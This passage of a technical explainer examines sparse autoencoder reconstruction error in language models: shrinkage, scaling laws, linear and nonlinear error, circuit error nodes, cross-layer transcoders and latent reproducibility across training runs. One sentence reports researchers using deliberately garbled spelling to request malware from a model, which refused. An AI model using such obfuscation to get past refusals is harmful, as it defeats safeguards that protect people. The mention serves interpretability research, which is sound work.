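Setting the derivative, $-2(a - f) + \lambda$, to zero gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best strength is zero. With $a = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the best strength is 2.5 and the loss is $0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75$, compared with 3 for a perfect reconstruction.

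This shrinkage subtracts the same amount from every strength, so at $\lambda = 1$ a feature of strength 10 loses 5%, a feature of strength 1 loses half, and a feature of strength 0.4 disappears. On tokens where a feature is weak, shrinkage looks the same as a missing latent. The calculation assumes that training fixes the length of each direction. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long.

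The test in which Gao and colleagues re-optimised the strengths of the active latents measures how much error comes from wrong strengths. With $S$ as the set of latents that the encoder activated, and the decoder frozen, they searched for the non-negative strengths that minimised

$$\Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i \Big\rVert_2^2.$$

The calculation predicts the increase found in ReLU SAEs. The changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and not biased in either direction, but they still noticeably improved the MSE and the language model's loss.

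Strengths can therefore be wrong even without shrinkage. One likely cause is that the encoder computes each latent's strength separately, although the latents' directions overlap. Suppose two active latents have true strengths 3 and 1, and the dot product of their directions is 0.2. If the encoder's rows equal the directions, it computes $3 + 0.2 \times 1 = 3.2$ and $1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.6$. Re-optimising the strengths gives 3 and 1 because it accounts for the overlap. A fixed offset can't correct these errors in general, because they depend on which other latents are active.

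The re-optimised strengths minimise squared error, but they aren't necessarily the features' true strengths. If the activation also contains a missing feature of strength 2 whose direction has a dot product of 0.3 with that of the only active latent, re-optimising adds 0.6 to that latent's strength to cover part of the missing feature. The test would then count some of the error caused by the missing feature as error caused by a wrong strength.

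Shrinkage is small in newer SAEs. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) found that the single factor that best rescales all of an SAE's reconstructions was close to 1, both for its own JumpReLU SAEs and for those in *Gemma Scope*. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark) found that *Gemma Scope* reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations. These results are compatible because an imperfect reconstruction has the lowest squared error when it is slightly shorter than the original. But a single factor can miss errors that cancel, when some latents are too strong and others too weak.

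### Error that remains as the dictionary grows

If the error came only from missing features, adding latents should eventually remove it. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the error with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k).$$

$L$ is the FVU. For a fixed $k$, the first term falls as a power of $n$, while the second doesn't depend on $n$ at all. With their fitted constants and $k = 32$, the first term is about $1.49\,n^{-0.163}$ and the second is about 0.199:

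| Latents | First term | Constant term | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 131,000 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 1.07 billion | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.250 |

The last row is an extrapolation far beyond the SAEs they trained. At 16.8 million latents, the constant is already two thirds of the error, and 64 times as many latents would lower the total by only a sixth. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 at the same width would lower the total further, to 0.231, but about two thirds of that fall comes from the first term, and the constant falls only to 0.177. The formula holds only while $k$ is small compared with the size of the activation.

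The formula fits much better with a constant than without one. The constant can't be the true limit of the error, because an infinitely wide SAE could give every activation its own latent, so Gao and colleagues initially expected no constant. They hypothesize that activations contain components ranging from highly structured to pure noise. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random Gaussian vectors, the error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 activations of the same size. At those rates, a thousandfold increase in width would cut the error by 24% for noise and by 83% for GPT-2.

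If part of an activation were noise, its error would look almost constant over any practical range of dictionary widths. The constant term in the fit therefore suggests that wider dictionaries alone may not remove the error. But the fit doesn't identify the cause, because any component whose error falls slowly enough with width would also produce a constant term.

The reconstruction error may also contain curved structure. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes an SAE's possible reconstructions as a cone, the set of points reachable by adding non-negative amounts of a few directions. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1. If eight latents are spaced evenly around the circle and only one can be active per token, the squared error is at most 0.146. With sixteen latents, it is at most 0.038. If two latents can be active,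 eight are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, because each point lies between two neighbouring directions. Whether a sparse sum can represent a curve therefore depends on how many latents can be active, and surfaces with more dimensions generally need more.

Zaher and colleagues looked for the constant term at other layers of Gemma 2, but only six layers had SAEs of enough different widths to fit one. Within each model, the constant was larger at layers where the activations lay on surfaces that were more curved and had more dimensions. To separate the effects of these two properties, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. Among those with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature explained 9%. At the largest width, curvature explained 51% of the variation in the remaining error, and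 the number of dimensions explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

These results make curvature a plausible cause of the constant. However, the largest SAEs in the artificial test had only 4,096 latents, and Zaher and colleagues don't claim that the error would persist at infinite width. The training budgets of the Gemma SAEs also differed between widths, so incomplete training could explain part of the fitted constant.

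Curved features could also leave too few latents for rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), analyse SAEs in which each latent serves a single feature and different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The training loss is then a sum of one term per feature, weighted by how often the feature is present, and the features share a fixed number of latents. Training could assign many latents to a common curved feature, each lowering its error slightly, and leave none for a rare feature. However, features in superposition overlap, so the subspaces can be only approximately perpendicular.

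### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the error vector, $e = x - \hat{x}$, directly. They used the *Gemma Scope* SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and another public set for Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and kept only the tokens after position 200, because earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct, which also excluded the massive activations at the first position. They fitted their regressions on about 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000.

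The first regression predicted the squared length of the error from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Engels and colleagues report that it explained 70% to 95% of the variance, although their layer-by-layer results were lower in the first and last few layers. The token's identity, the activation's length, the number of active latents and the model's loss were much worse predictors, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

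Missing features would explain this. Suppose the features have perpendicular unit directions $d_i$, and each is either inactive or active at a fixed strength $s_i$. If the error consists of features missing from the dictionary, its squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the missing features that are active. The dot product of the activation with $\sum_i s_i d_i$, summed over all the missing features, gives exactly this number. But the length would also be predictable if the error were pure noise that was larger on some topics, as long as the topic could be read linearly from the activation. Predictable length therefore doesn't establish that features are missing.

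The second regression predicted the error vector itself, by finding the matrix $B$ that made $Bx$ as close as possible to $e$. Averaged over coordinates, it explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, with lower values for wider SAEs and for those with a higher L0. Engels and colleagues call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder, $e - Bx$, the nonlinear error. They then measured the share of the activation's variance left unexplained after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction:

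$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx).$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of variance explained. In the middle layers studied most closely, the nonlinear FVU was roughly constant across widths at a fixed L0. As a made-up example, a narrow SAE might have an FVU of 0.30 with 50% of the error linearly predictable, and a wide one an FVU of 0.22 with 32% predictable. Both would have a nonlinear FVU of about 0.15, so widening the dictionary would have reduced only the linearly predictable error.

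The nonlinear FVU fell when L0 increased. At other layers it also seemed to fall somewhat with width, but there were too few SAEs to be sure. The middle-layer pattern held for individual tokens as well as on average. Tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly were usually hard for larger ones to reconstruct too.

Shrinkage can also produce linear error. If an SAE always returned $0.9x$, its error would be $0.1x$, which is perfectly predictable from $x$. Engels and colleagues checked for this by comparing the directions of $Bx$ and $x$. The cosine similarity was about 0.5, whereas uniform shrinkage would make it close to 1. This result doesn't rule out shrinkage that affects some latents more than others.

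Some linear error is unavoidable even when the SAE has found every feature. Suppose a single feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the SAE reconstructs it as 0.25 in the lower half of the range and 0.75 in the upper half. The FVU is 25%, and a straight line also predicts 25% of the error's variance. More generally, if the decoder is optimal for squared error, the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, and a linear map predicts a share of the total error at least as large as the FVU. A share well above the FVU means that the error is concentrated in directions the SAE reconstructs badly. This fits Engels and colleagues' interpretation that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

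### Whether the two parts differ

Engels and colleagues tested whether linear error resembles a sum of features more than nonlinear error does. They first repeated the length regression on each type of error across 329 SAEs. The squared length of the original activation was almost perfectly predictable. The length of the linear error was more predictable than that of the nonlinear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer sparse features.

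They then trained one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error. The errors came from a *Gemma Scope* SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two kinds of error were about equal in size. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of about 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the one trained on linear error. In an automated interpretability test on 1,000 latents from each SAE, those from the SAE trained on linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher.

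Both differences are modest. The SAE trained on nonlinear error still explained about 41% of that error's variance, so the nonlinear error has some structure. The comparison also favours the linear error, because $Bx$ is a linear transformation of the whole activation. Every feature in $x$, including those the original SAE had already found, contributes to $Bx$ unless $B$ maps that feature's direction to zero. Interpretable latents in the linear error therefore don't necessarily correspond to features the original SAE missed.

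Engels and colleagues measured how each part of the error affects the model's predictions by running Gemma 2 9B on the SAE reconstruction with either the linear or the nonlinear part added back. Adding back either part reduced the loss increase roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have reduced it slightly more than expected. The nonlinear error therefore doesn't lie mainly in directions that the later layers ignore. But random noise also changes predictions, so this test doesn't show that either part contains features.

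### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

If the encoder caused the nonlinear error by choosing the wrong latents, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a search that adds one latent at a time, choosing the one that best matches the remaining error and adjusting the strengths of those already chosen. The search used the same number of latents for each activation as the original SAE. Unlike the test with fixed active latents, it could correct both the choice of latents and their strengths.

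Gradient pursuit reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suggest that it mainly fixes easy linear errors such as shrinkage. The result is hard to reconcile with another of their hypotheses, that nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE's imperfect approximation of features it has already learned. Perhaps the greedy search makes many of the same mistakes as the encoder, or perhaps the dictionary's directions are slightly wrong, which no encoder could fix.

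Their second approach used reconstructions from SAEs at the previous layer, and at the attention and MLP sublayers that feed the residual stream, because these might contain information the residual-stream SAE missed. Linear regressions on these reconstructions predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. This could help researchers trace computations across layers, but it explains part of the error using other SAEs' dictionaries and doesn't improve the residual-stream SAE's own dictionary.

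The SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ predicted 50% of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues warn that this may be misleading, because the nonlinear error is $x - \hat{x} - Bx$ and so partly a function of $\hat{x}$. If the decoder is optimal for squared error, $\hat{x}$ can't linearly predict any of the total error, since the decoder would already include any such correction. The best linear prediction of the nonlinear error from $\hat{x}$ is then $-B\hat{x}$, which only cancels part of the linear error $Bx$.

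### The "absent features" label

Engels and colleagues divide the linear error further, into a part they call absent features and a part that would remain at any width. They start from a model in which an activation is a sparse sum of features $y_i$ with strengths $w_i$, plus a dense component that has no sparse description. If the SAE has learned approximate versions, $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{w}_i$, of the first $m$ features, its error is

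$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i > m} w_i y_i + \sum_{i \le m} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right) + \text{Dense}(x).$$

The first sum contains the features the autoencoder is missing, and the second contains errors in the features it has learned. Computing these terms for a real model requires knowing the model's features, so Engels and colleagues estimated them from how the error changes with the autoencoder's width. They fitted a power law plus a constant to the total FVU and a horizontal line to the nonlinear FVU. They attributed the part of the total FVU above the fitted constant to missing features. The gap between that constant and the horizontal line is the remaining linear error.

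In the made-up example, if the fitted constant were 0.18, the narrow SAE's FVU of 0.30 would consist of 0.12 from absent features, 0.03 from remaining linear error and 0.15 from nonlinear error. The 0.30 and 0.15 are measurements, but the 0.12 also depends on extrapolating the total FVU to infinite width, and attributing it to absent features depends on the model of activations above.

They tested the method on artificial activations made from an SAE's own latents, so they knew which features were present. They hid some latents to imitate missing features. To imitate the other two terms, they added dense noise before a second pass through the SAE and more noise to the reconstruction afterwards. The estimates correlated at 0.98 with the dense noise and 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstruction.

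However, the method failed on sums of random vectors. Engels and colleagues used 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space and removed some of them to imitate missing features. Even without noise, the linear prediction didn't recover everything missing, and it did worst when they had removed an intermediate number of directions.

When the directions of missing features overlap with those of other features, a linear map from the activation can't fully predict the error they cause. Suppose the missing features are independent of the others, hold a share $p$ of the variance and point equally in all directions. The best linear prediction of the error from the activation $x$ is then $px$, which explains only a share $p$ of the error's variance. The unexplained part equals $p(1-p)$ of the activation's variance. With $p = 0.2$, 80% of the error would count as nonlinear even though all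 of it came from missing features. In real activations, the method works only to the extent that missing features lie in subspaces that other features rarely use, so the nonlinear error could still contain features the SAE has missed.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also caution against overinterpreting the split. An $R^2$ averaged over coordinates isn't the share of total error variance that is predictable. If one coordinate has an error variance of 100 and an $R^2$ of 0, and another has a variance of 1 and an $R^2$ of 1, the average is 50% but the predictable share is about 1%. The two figures can differ most when variance is concentrated in a few coordinates, as Delisle and Tan found for massive activations. Shi, Li and colleagues add that linearly predictable structure needn't consist of interpretable features, and that the remainder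 needn't be purely nonlinear.

An SAE can also miss a feature for reasons other than having too few latents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that an optimal dictionary's error must satisfy, and finds that a feature can stay in the error if it varies widely while each of the dictionary's latents is off. SAEs of several sizes trained on web text violated these conditions on some code, which suggests that the features an SAE should have learned depend on the text.

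To test the effect of narrower training text, O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than *Gemma Scope* SAEs of similar size, and less of their error was linearly predictable. The researchers conclude that the general-purpose SAEs had missed linear structure that the medical ones learned, and describe the remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear. They also found latents for specific medical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis, which is more direct evidence of better coverage.

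The drop in linear predictability is weaker evidence. An SAE with a lower FVU has a lower guaranteed minimum of linear error, so some drop could occur without any new features. The reported nonlinear FVU is also higher. Because nonlinear FVU is defined as a share of the activation's variance, this result, taken literally, means that the nonlinear error itself grew even though the total error fell.

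When the linear error shrinks as a dictionary gets wider, the new latents may represent features that smaller SAEs lacked or finer versions of features they already had. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger SAEs gained both kinds of latent. To separate their effects, researchers could remove from a wide SAE only the latents with no counterpart in a narrower one and measure how much of the linear error returns.

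## What an output gap says about missing features

When substituting an SAE's reconstruction changes a model's predictions, the SAE must have altered something that the later layers respond to. Features missing from the dictionary are only one possible cause. The encoder may have activated the wrong latents, or the right ones at the wrong strengths. A few latents may be unable to reconstruct a curved feature, or the lost part may be noise that happens to affect the output. Too much of the error may lie in a few sensitive directions, which a rank-2 correction can partly fix. The test text may also differ from the SAE's training text. Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts doesn't cleanly separate these causes.

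### Evidence for a missing feature

The best evidence of a missing feature would be a wider SAE with new latents that close the gap on the tokens where they are active. If a wider SAE had a latent for earthquakes and a narrow one didn't, a researcher could add that latent to the narrow dictionary, re-optimise the strengths and repeat the substitution. If the KL divergence fell from 2 nats to 0.4 on passages about earthquakes and hardly changed elsewhere, a missing feature would be the most likely explanation. Correcting an error in a few directions that strongly affect the output in general would probably also lower the KL on many unrelated passages.

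The test needs a control, because almost any change that brings the reconstruction closer to the activation lowers the KL. One option is to move the narrow SAE's reconstruction directly towards the original activation until the squared error has fallen by as much as it does when the new latent is added. If adding the latent lowers the KL more than this control does, the latent's direction affects the model's output more than the rest of the error does.

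Wider SAEs contain some latents for new concepts and others that are finer versions of latents a smaller SAE already had. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake latents with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. The smallest SAE's single San Francisco latent split into two latents in the 4-million-latent SAE and eleven in the 34-million-latent one. Either kind of new latent can reduce the average gap.

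### Why the average can't count features

Suppose that missing feature $j$ is present on a share $r_j$ of tokens and that losing it raises the loss there by $c_j$ nats on average. If the features affect the output independently, the average loss increase is

$$\Delta L = \sum_j r_j c_j.$$

A missing feature that occurs on one token in a million and adds 5 nats to the output gap there adds 0.000005 nats to the average gap. It would take 20,000 such features to produce an average gap of 0.1 nats. A single missing feature that adds 0.1 nats on every token would produce the same average, as would ten that each add 1 nat on a different 1% of tokens. The average gap therefore puts almost no limit on the number of missing features, and neither does a compute equivalent calculated from it.

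Features can also be redundant, in which case the effects of losing each one separately don't add up to the effect of losing them together. If a model can recognise French text from either of two features, losing one might produce no output gap, while losing both produces a gap of several nats. An SAE with no output gap could therefore still have missed one of them.

An ordinary test of half a million independently drawn tokens has a 61% chance of never including the one-in-a-million feature. If the feature does appear, sampling noise hides its effect. For example, if the loss increase has a standard deviation of 1 nat across tokens, its average over half a million tokens has a standard error of 0.0014 nats, almost 300 times the feature's contribution.

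Such a loss is much easier to find by testing passages that contain the concept. With 100 of these passages, the same noise gives a standard error of 0.1 nats, small compared with an effect of 5 nats. But the researcher has to know which concept to test, and the average gap doesn't help choose one.

### Concept frequency and coverage

Templeton and colleagues measured coverage more directly, by checking whether particular concepts had their own latents. They gave Claude a short prompt containing the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, and a person judged whether any of the explanations specifically named the concept.

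Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They took this as evidence that the model has many more features than they had found. Their method may slightly understate coverage, since a borough's latent could have been active without being among the five most active.

A concept was much more likely to have a latent if it appeared often in text. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Common elements almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't.

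A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that were ever active. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones. The threshold was therefore roughly one appearance in 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for all three SAEs nearly coincided. If the pattern continues, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

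Rare concepts could plausibly account for much of an output gap, even though each one contributes almost nothing. As a made-up illustration, suppose the $n$th most common concept appears once in every $n$ tokens, and an SAE has latents for exactly the first 12 million. The concepts ranked from 12 million to 1 billion would together appear about 4.4 times per token, because $\ln(1{,}000/12) \approx 4.4$. If each appearance added 0.02 nats to the gap, these concepts would add about 0.09 nats per token in total, but none would add more than 0.000000002 nats on its own.

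A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. An SAE could therefore lack a New York City latent and still preserve every prediction about the city. A small output gap doesn't show that each concept has its own latent, so coverage by individual latents has to be measured separately.

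It is also unclear whether the SAE's training data or the model's matters more for which concepts get latents. The SAEs were trained on much the same mix of text as Claude, so a concept that was rare in their data was also rare in the model's. The medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the SAE's data matters at least partly, since training on medical text produced latents for specific diseases in a model that had already finished training.

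### Error nodes in circuits

Researchers can explain one behaviour without a complete dictionary if they keep the SAE's error in the calculation and measure how much of the behaviour depends on it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this for Pythia-70M in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of every layer. They wrote each activation as its reconstruction plus the reconstruction error, which is an exact sum and so doesn't change the model's predictions. They then treated the model as a network whose nodes are the latents and errors at each token position. A circuit is a small part of this network that accounts for a behaviour.

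One of the behaviours was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The procedure was:

1. Take two inputs that differ only in number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric such as the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is".
2. Record the value of every latent and every error on both inputs.
3. For each node, estimate how much the metric would change on the first input if that node alone took its value from the second.
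4. Keep the nodes with the largest effects, and estimate the connections between them in a similar way.

Running the model once per node would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect in step 3 by multiplying the change in the node's value by the gradient of the metric. For an error node, both are vectors of 512 numbers, and the estimate is their dot product. Estimates from a single gradient were inaccurate in the first layers, so they averaged the gradients at ten points between the node's old and new values.

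Marks and colleagues tested each circuit by fixing every node outside it at its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But some of the nodes in the smaller circuit were reconstruction errors, and an error node can carry far more information than a neuron. When they removed the errors in the residual stream, performance dropped severely, and even large circuits couldn't restore it. Removing the errors in the attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less.

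The errors held only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, so a small amount of unexplained variance can carry much of the information a task needs. This result shows that the loss matters to subject-verb agreement, which an average over ordinary text couldn't show, but it doesn't identify what was lost. An error node that carries information about grammatical number might contain a missing feature, or it might contain the shortfall from a plural latent that activates too weakly.

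The latents were necessary too, since removing a few of the most important ones destroyed the model's performance on the task even with every error left in place. Marks and colleagues also noticed that better SAEs tended to leave a smaller share of the effect in the error nodes, and suggested using this share to measure SAE quality. This measure would have an advantage over the average gap because it applies to a chosen behaviour. But a circuit small enough to read can still omit a lot. The one they examined in detail had 86 nodes and accounted for 21% of performance.

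### Replacement models

A stricter test discards the errors and runs the model on latents at many layers at once. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic did this with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An ordinary transcoder's latents serve a single MLP sublayer, but each latent in a CLT reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ is the vector of latent strengths at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

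$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}.$$

The replacement model uses these predictions in place of every MLP output and leaves the attention sublayers running as usual. Errors can therefore build up from layer to layer, as they do when researchers insert several SAEs at once.

Ameisen and colleagues tested a CLT with 10 million latents, of which 88 were active on an average token, on an 18-layer language model. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. To leave out uninteresting cases, they had selected prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives the figure as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, which readers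 could easily mistake for a rate on ordinary text.

Even a rate of 50% could result from small errors at each layer. The model has 17 MLP sublayers, and if each replacement independently had a 4% chance of changing the top prediction, about half of the predictions would stay the same after all 17 replacements. The rate also doesn't show how many features are missing, since one bad layer could have the same effect as many slightly inaccurate ones.

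Ameisen and colleagues built a local replacement model to study a particular prompt. It adds the error back at every layer and keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run. Its output matches the original model's exactly only because of these corrections. The useful measurement is again how much of the output depends on the errors, which appear in the resulting graph as nodes with no inputs.

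Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from latents or the input text rather than from errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input text. In one example, the cross-layer transcoder's graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was nearly the same at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

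Longer paths may explain the difference. In another example, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If every node received 80% of its input from explained sources, 64% of the influence would remain explained after two steps but only 41% after four. A researcher tracing a long chain of reasoning therefore needs much better reconstructions than one studying a single step.

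Errors can also dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues used deliberately garbled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. The CLT may have lacked latents for text like this, or had suitable latents that didn't activate on such unusual input.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports much higher agreement. Its replacement model, built from transcoders, matched the top prediction of a 0.6-billion-parameter model 98.7% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 50%, because the two studies used different language models, transcoders and prompts. The 2026 study tested 50 prompts from each stage of its own memory tasks, whereas Ameisen and colleagues picked predictions that the model was unsure of.

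The study did not find a certain kind of circuit in this model, and it concludes from the 98.7% figure that poor decomposition was not the reason. Matching predictions are not enough to establish this, because the transcoders could produce the right token through different steps from the model's.

### A small gap with the wrong latents

A small output gap is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. In the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token reconstructs every activation perfectly but reveals no structure. This SAE has a latent for every possible direction, and its encoder and decoder use the same unit vectors. The encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with the activation. The latent that points exactly along the activation scores highest, and its score equals the activation's length. Multiplying that latent's direction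 by its score gives the original activation, so the output gap is zero at an L0 of 1.

A finite dictionary can do the same on a finite text, with one latent for each token's activation. Testing on new text catches this memorisation. An SAE could also use two latents for each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. For GPT-2 small, this would give a perfect reconstruction on any text with only 1,536 latents, but about 768 of them would be active on every token, which reporting L0 would reveal.

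Neither check is enough for less extreme cases. Suppose a model represents French and law along perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 0 or 1. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs everything perfectly and activates both latents on French legal text. A second SAE with three latents, for French outside the law, law outside French, and French law, also reconstructs everything perfectly, on old and new text alike, but never activates more than one latent at a time. Its L1 penalty on French legal text is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, compared with 2 for the first SAE. Training for sparsity therefore favours the second dictionary, although the model uses the variables in the first.

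The same problem can affect whole circuits. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tests CLTs on a toy model with a known computation. The CLTs could replace a chain of logical steps with a sum of single-step shortcuts that gave the same behaviour. For example, a model might first compute "A and B" and then combine the result with C, while a CLT latent detects all three at once and writes the answer directly to the later layer. Common sparsity penalties can favour the shortcut because it uses fewer latents. The evidence that this also happens in real language models is preliminary.

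Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with zero squared error on its training data might compute a different function from the original model. To check for this, they made the same changes to activations in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. Larger dictionaries matched the original's top prediction more often, but they seemed slightly less faithful to its mechanism, as measured by the effects of these changes.

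A low KL can also coexist with poor coverage of specific concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) evaluates transcoders against the model's own MLP neurons. The neuron method keeps only the 50 or so most active neurons on each token and applies a learned linear correction to the result. On Gemma 3 4B, it had a lower KL than the transcoders but a much higher FVU.

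They then tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they chose the latent and the neuron that best detected it, and checked whether the phrase appeared where each was most active. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder latents and for almost none with neurons. So the neurons preserved the output better even though almost none were dedicated to these phrases. Their low KL may come partly from the linear correction, which was trained partly on KL. Training SAEs on KL didn't reliably improve their latents.

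### Latents that differ between training runs

If a small gap meant that an SAE had found the model's features, two SAEs with small gaps should have found the same ones. Researchers test whether two SAEs share features by pairing their latents one to one to maximize the total cosine similarity between paired directions. They usually count a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder directions give the same pairing and both similarities are above 0.7.

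An early test by EleutherAI compared two SAEs for an MLP in Pythia-160M. Each had about 32,000 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, but from different random starting weights. The two SAEs shared only 53% of their latents. Even with a third SAE included, 35% of the first SAE's latents had no counterpart in either of the others. Some of these latents had clear interpretations, so the other two SAEs had missed interpretable latents despite having the same design and training data as the first. The proportion of shared latents fell as the SAEs got wider.

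In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison of training budgets, where loss recovered levelled off long before the dictionaries agreed, the measured agreement also depended heavily on the definition of a match. After their TopK variant with about 16,000 latents had trained on 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder directions led to the same counterpart in the reference SAE for 67% of latents, but only 2% passed the 0.7 threshold. Weakly matched latents can have little in common. In one moderately similar pair, the first latent responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code. In an SAE with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, 28% of latents passed the threshold at 5 million activations and 47% at 50 million.

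These percentages may overstate how well the latents would reproduce in independent runs. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. With tens of thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights, which could account for some of the similarity.

Two other studies from 2026 follow SAEs through training. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu first studied SAEs on a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but dictionaries from different starting points kept becoming more similar for over 1,000 passes. Liu measured similarity by finding the highest cosine similarity between each direction in one dictionary and any direction in the other, then averaging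 the results. The average eventually reached 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries.

The random baseline matters because a large dictionary always contains a direction fairly similar to any given one. Here the baseline was about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would have scored only 3.3 times as high as random ones. In larger models, random directions are closer to perpendicular, so the baseline is lower. The ratios of 4.3 to 4.7 that Liu found for Pythia-410M therefore don't mean that its dictionaries agreed more than those for the arithmetic model.

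*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar delay. With limited training on stored activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training brought the directions closer together, but agreement in when the latents were active and what they did improved more slowly, so latents with similar directions can still behave differently.

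The disagreement depends on width as well as training time. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted how many transcoder latents recurred in a second training run at different widths, and how many of those closely matched a single MLP neuron.

| Latents in the transcoder | Latents that recur | Recurring latents that match a neuron | Share of all activations from recurring latents (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
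| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 24.9 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7 |

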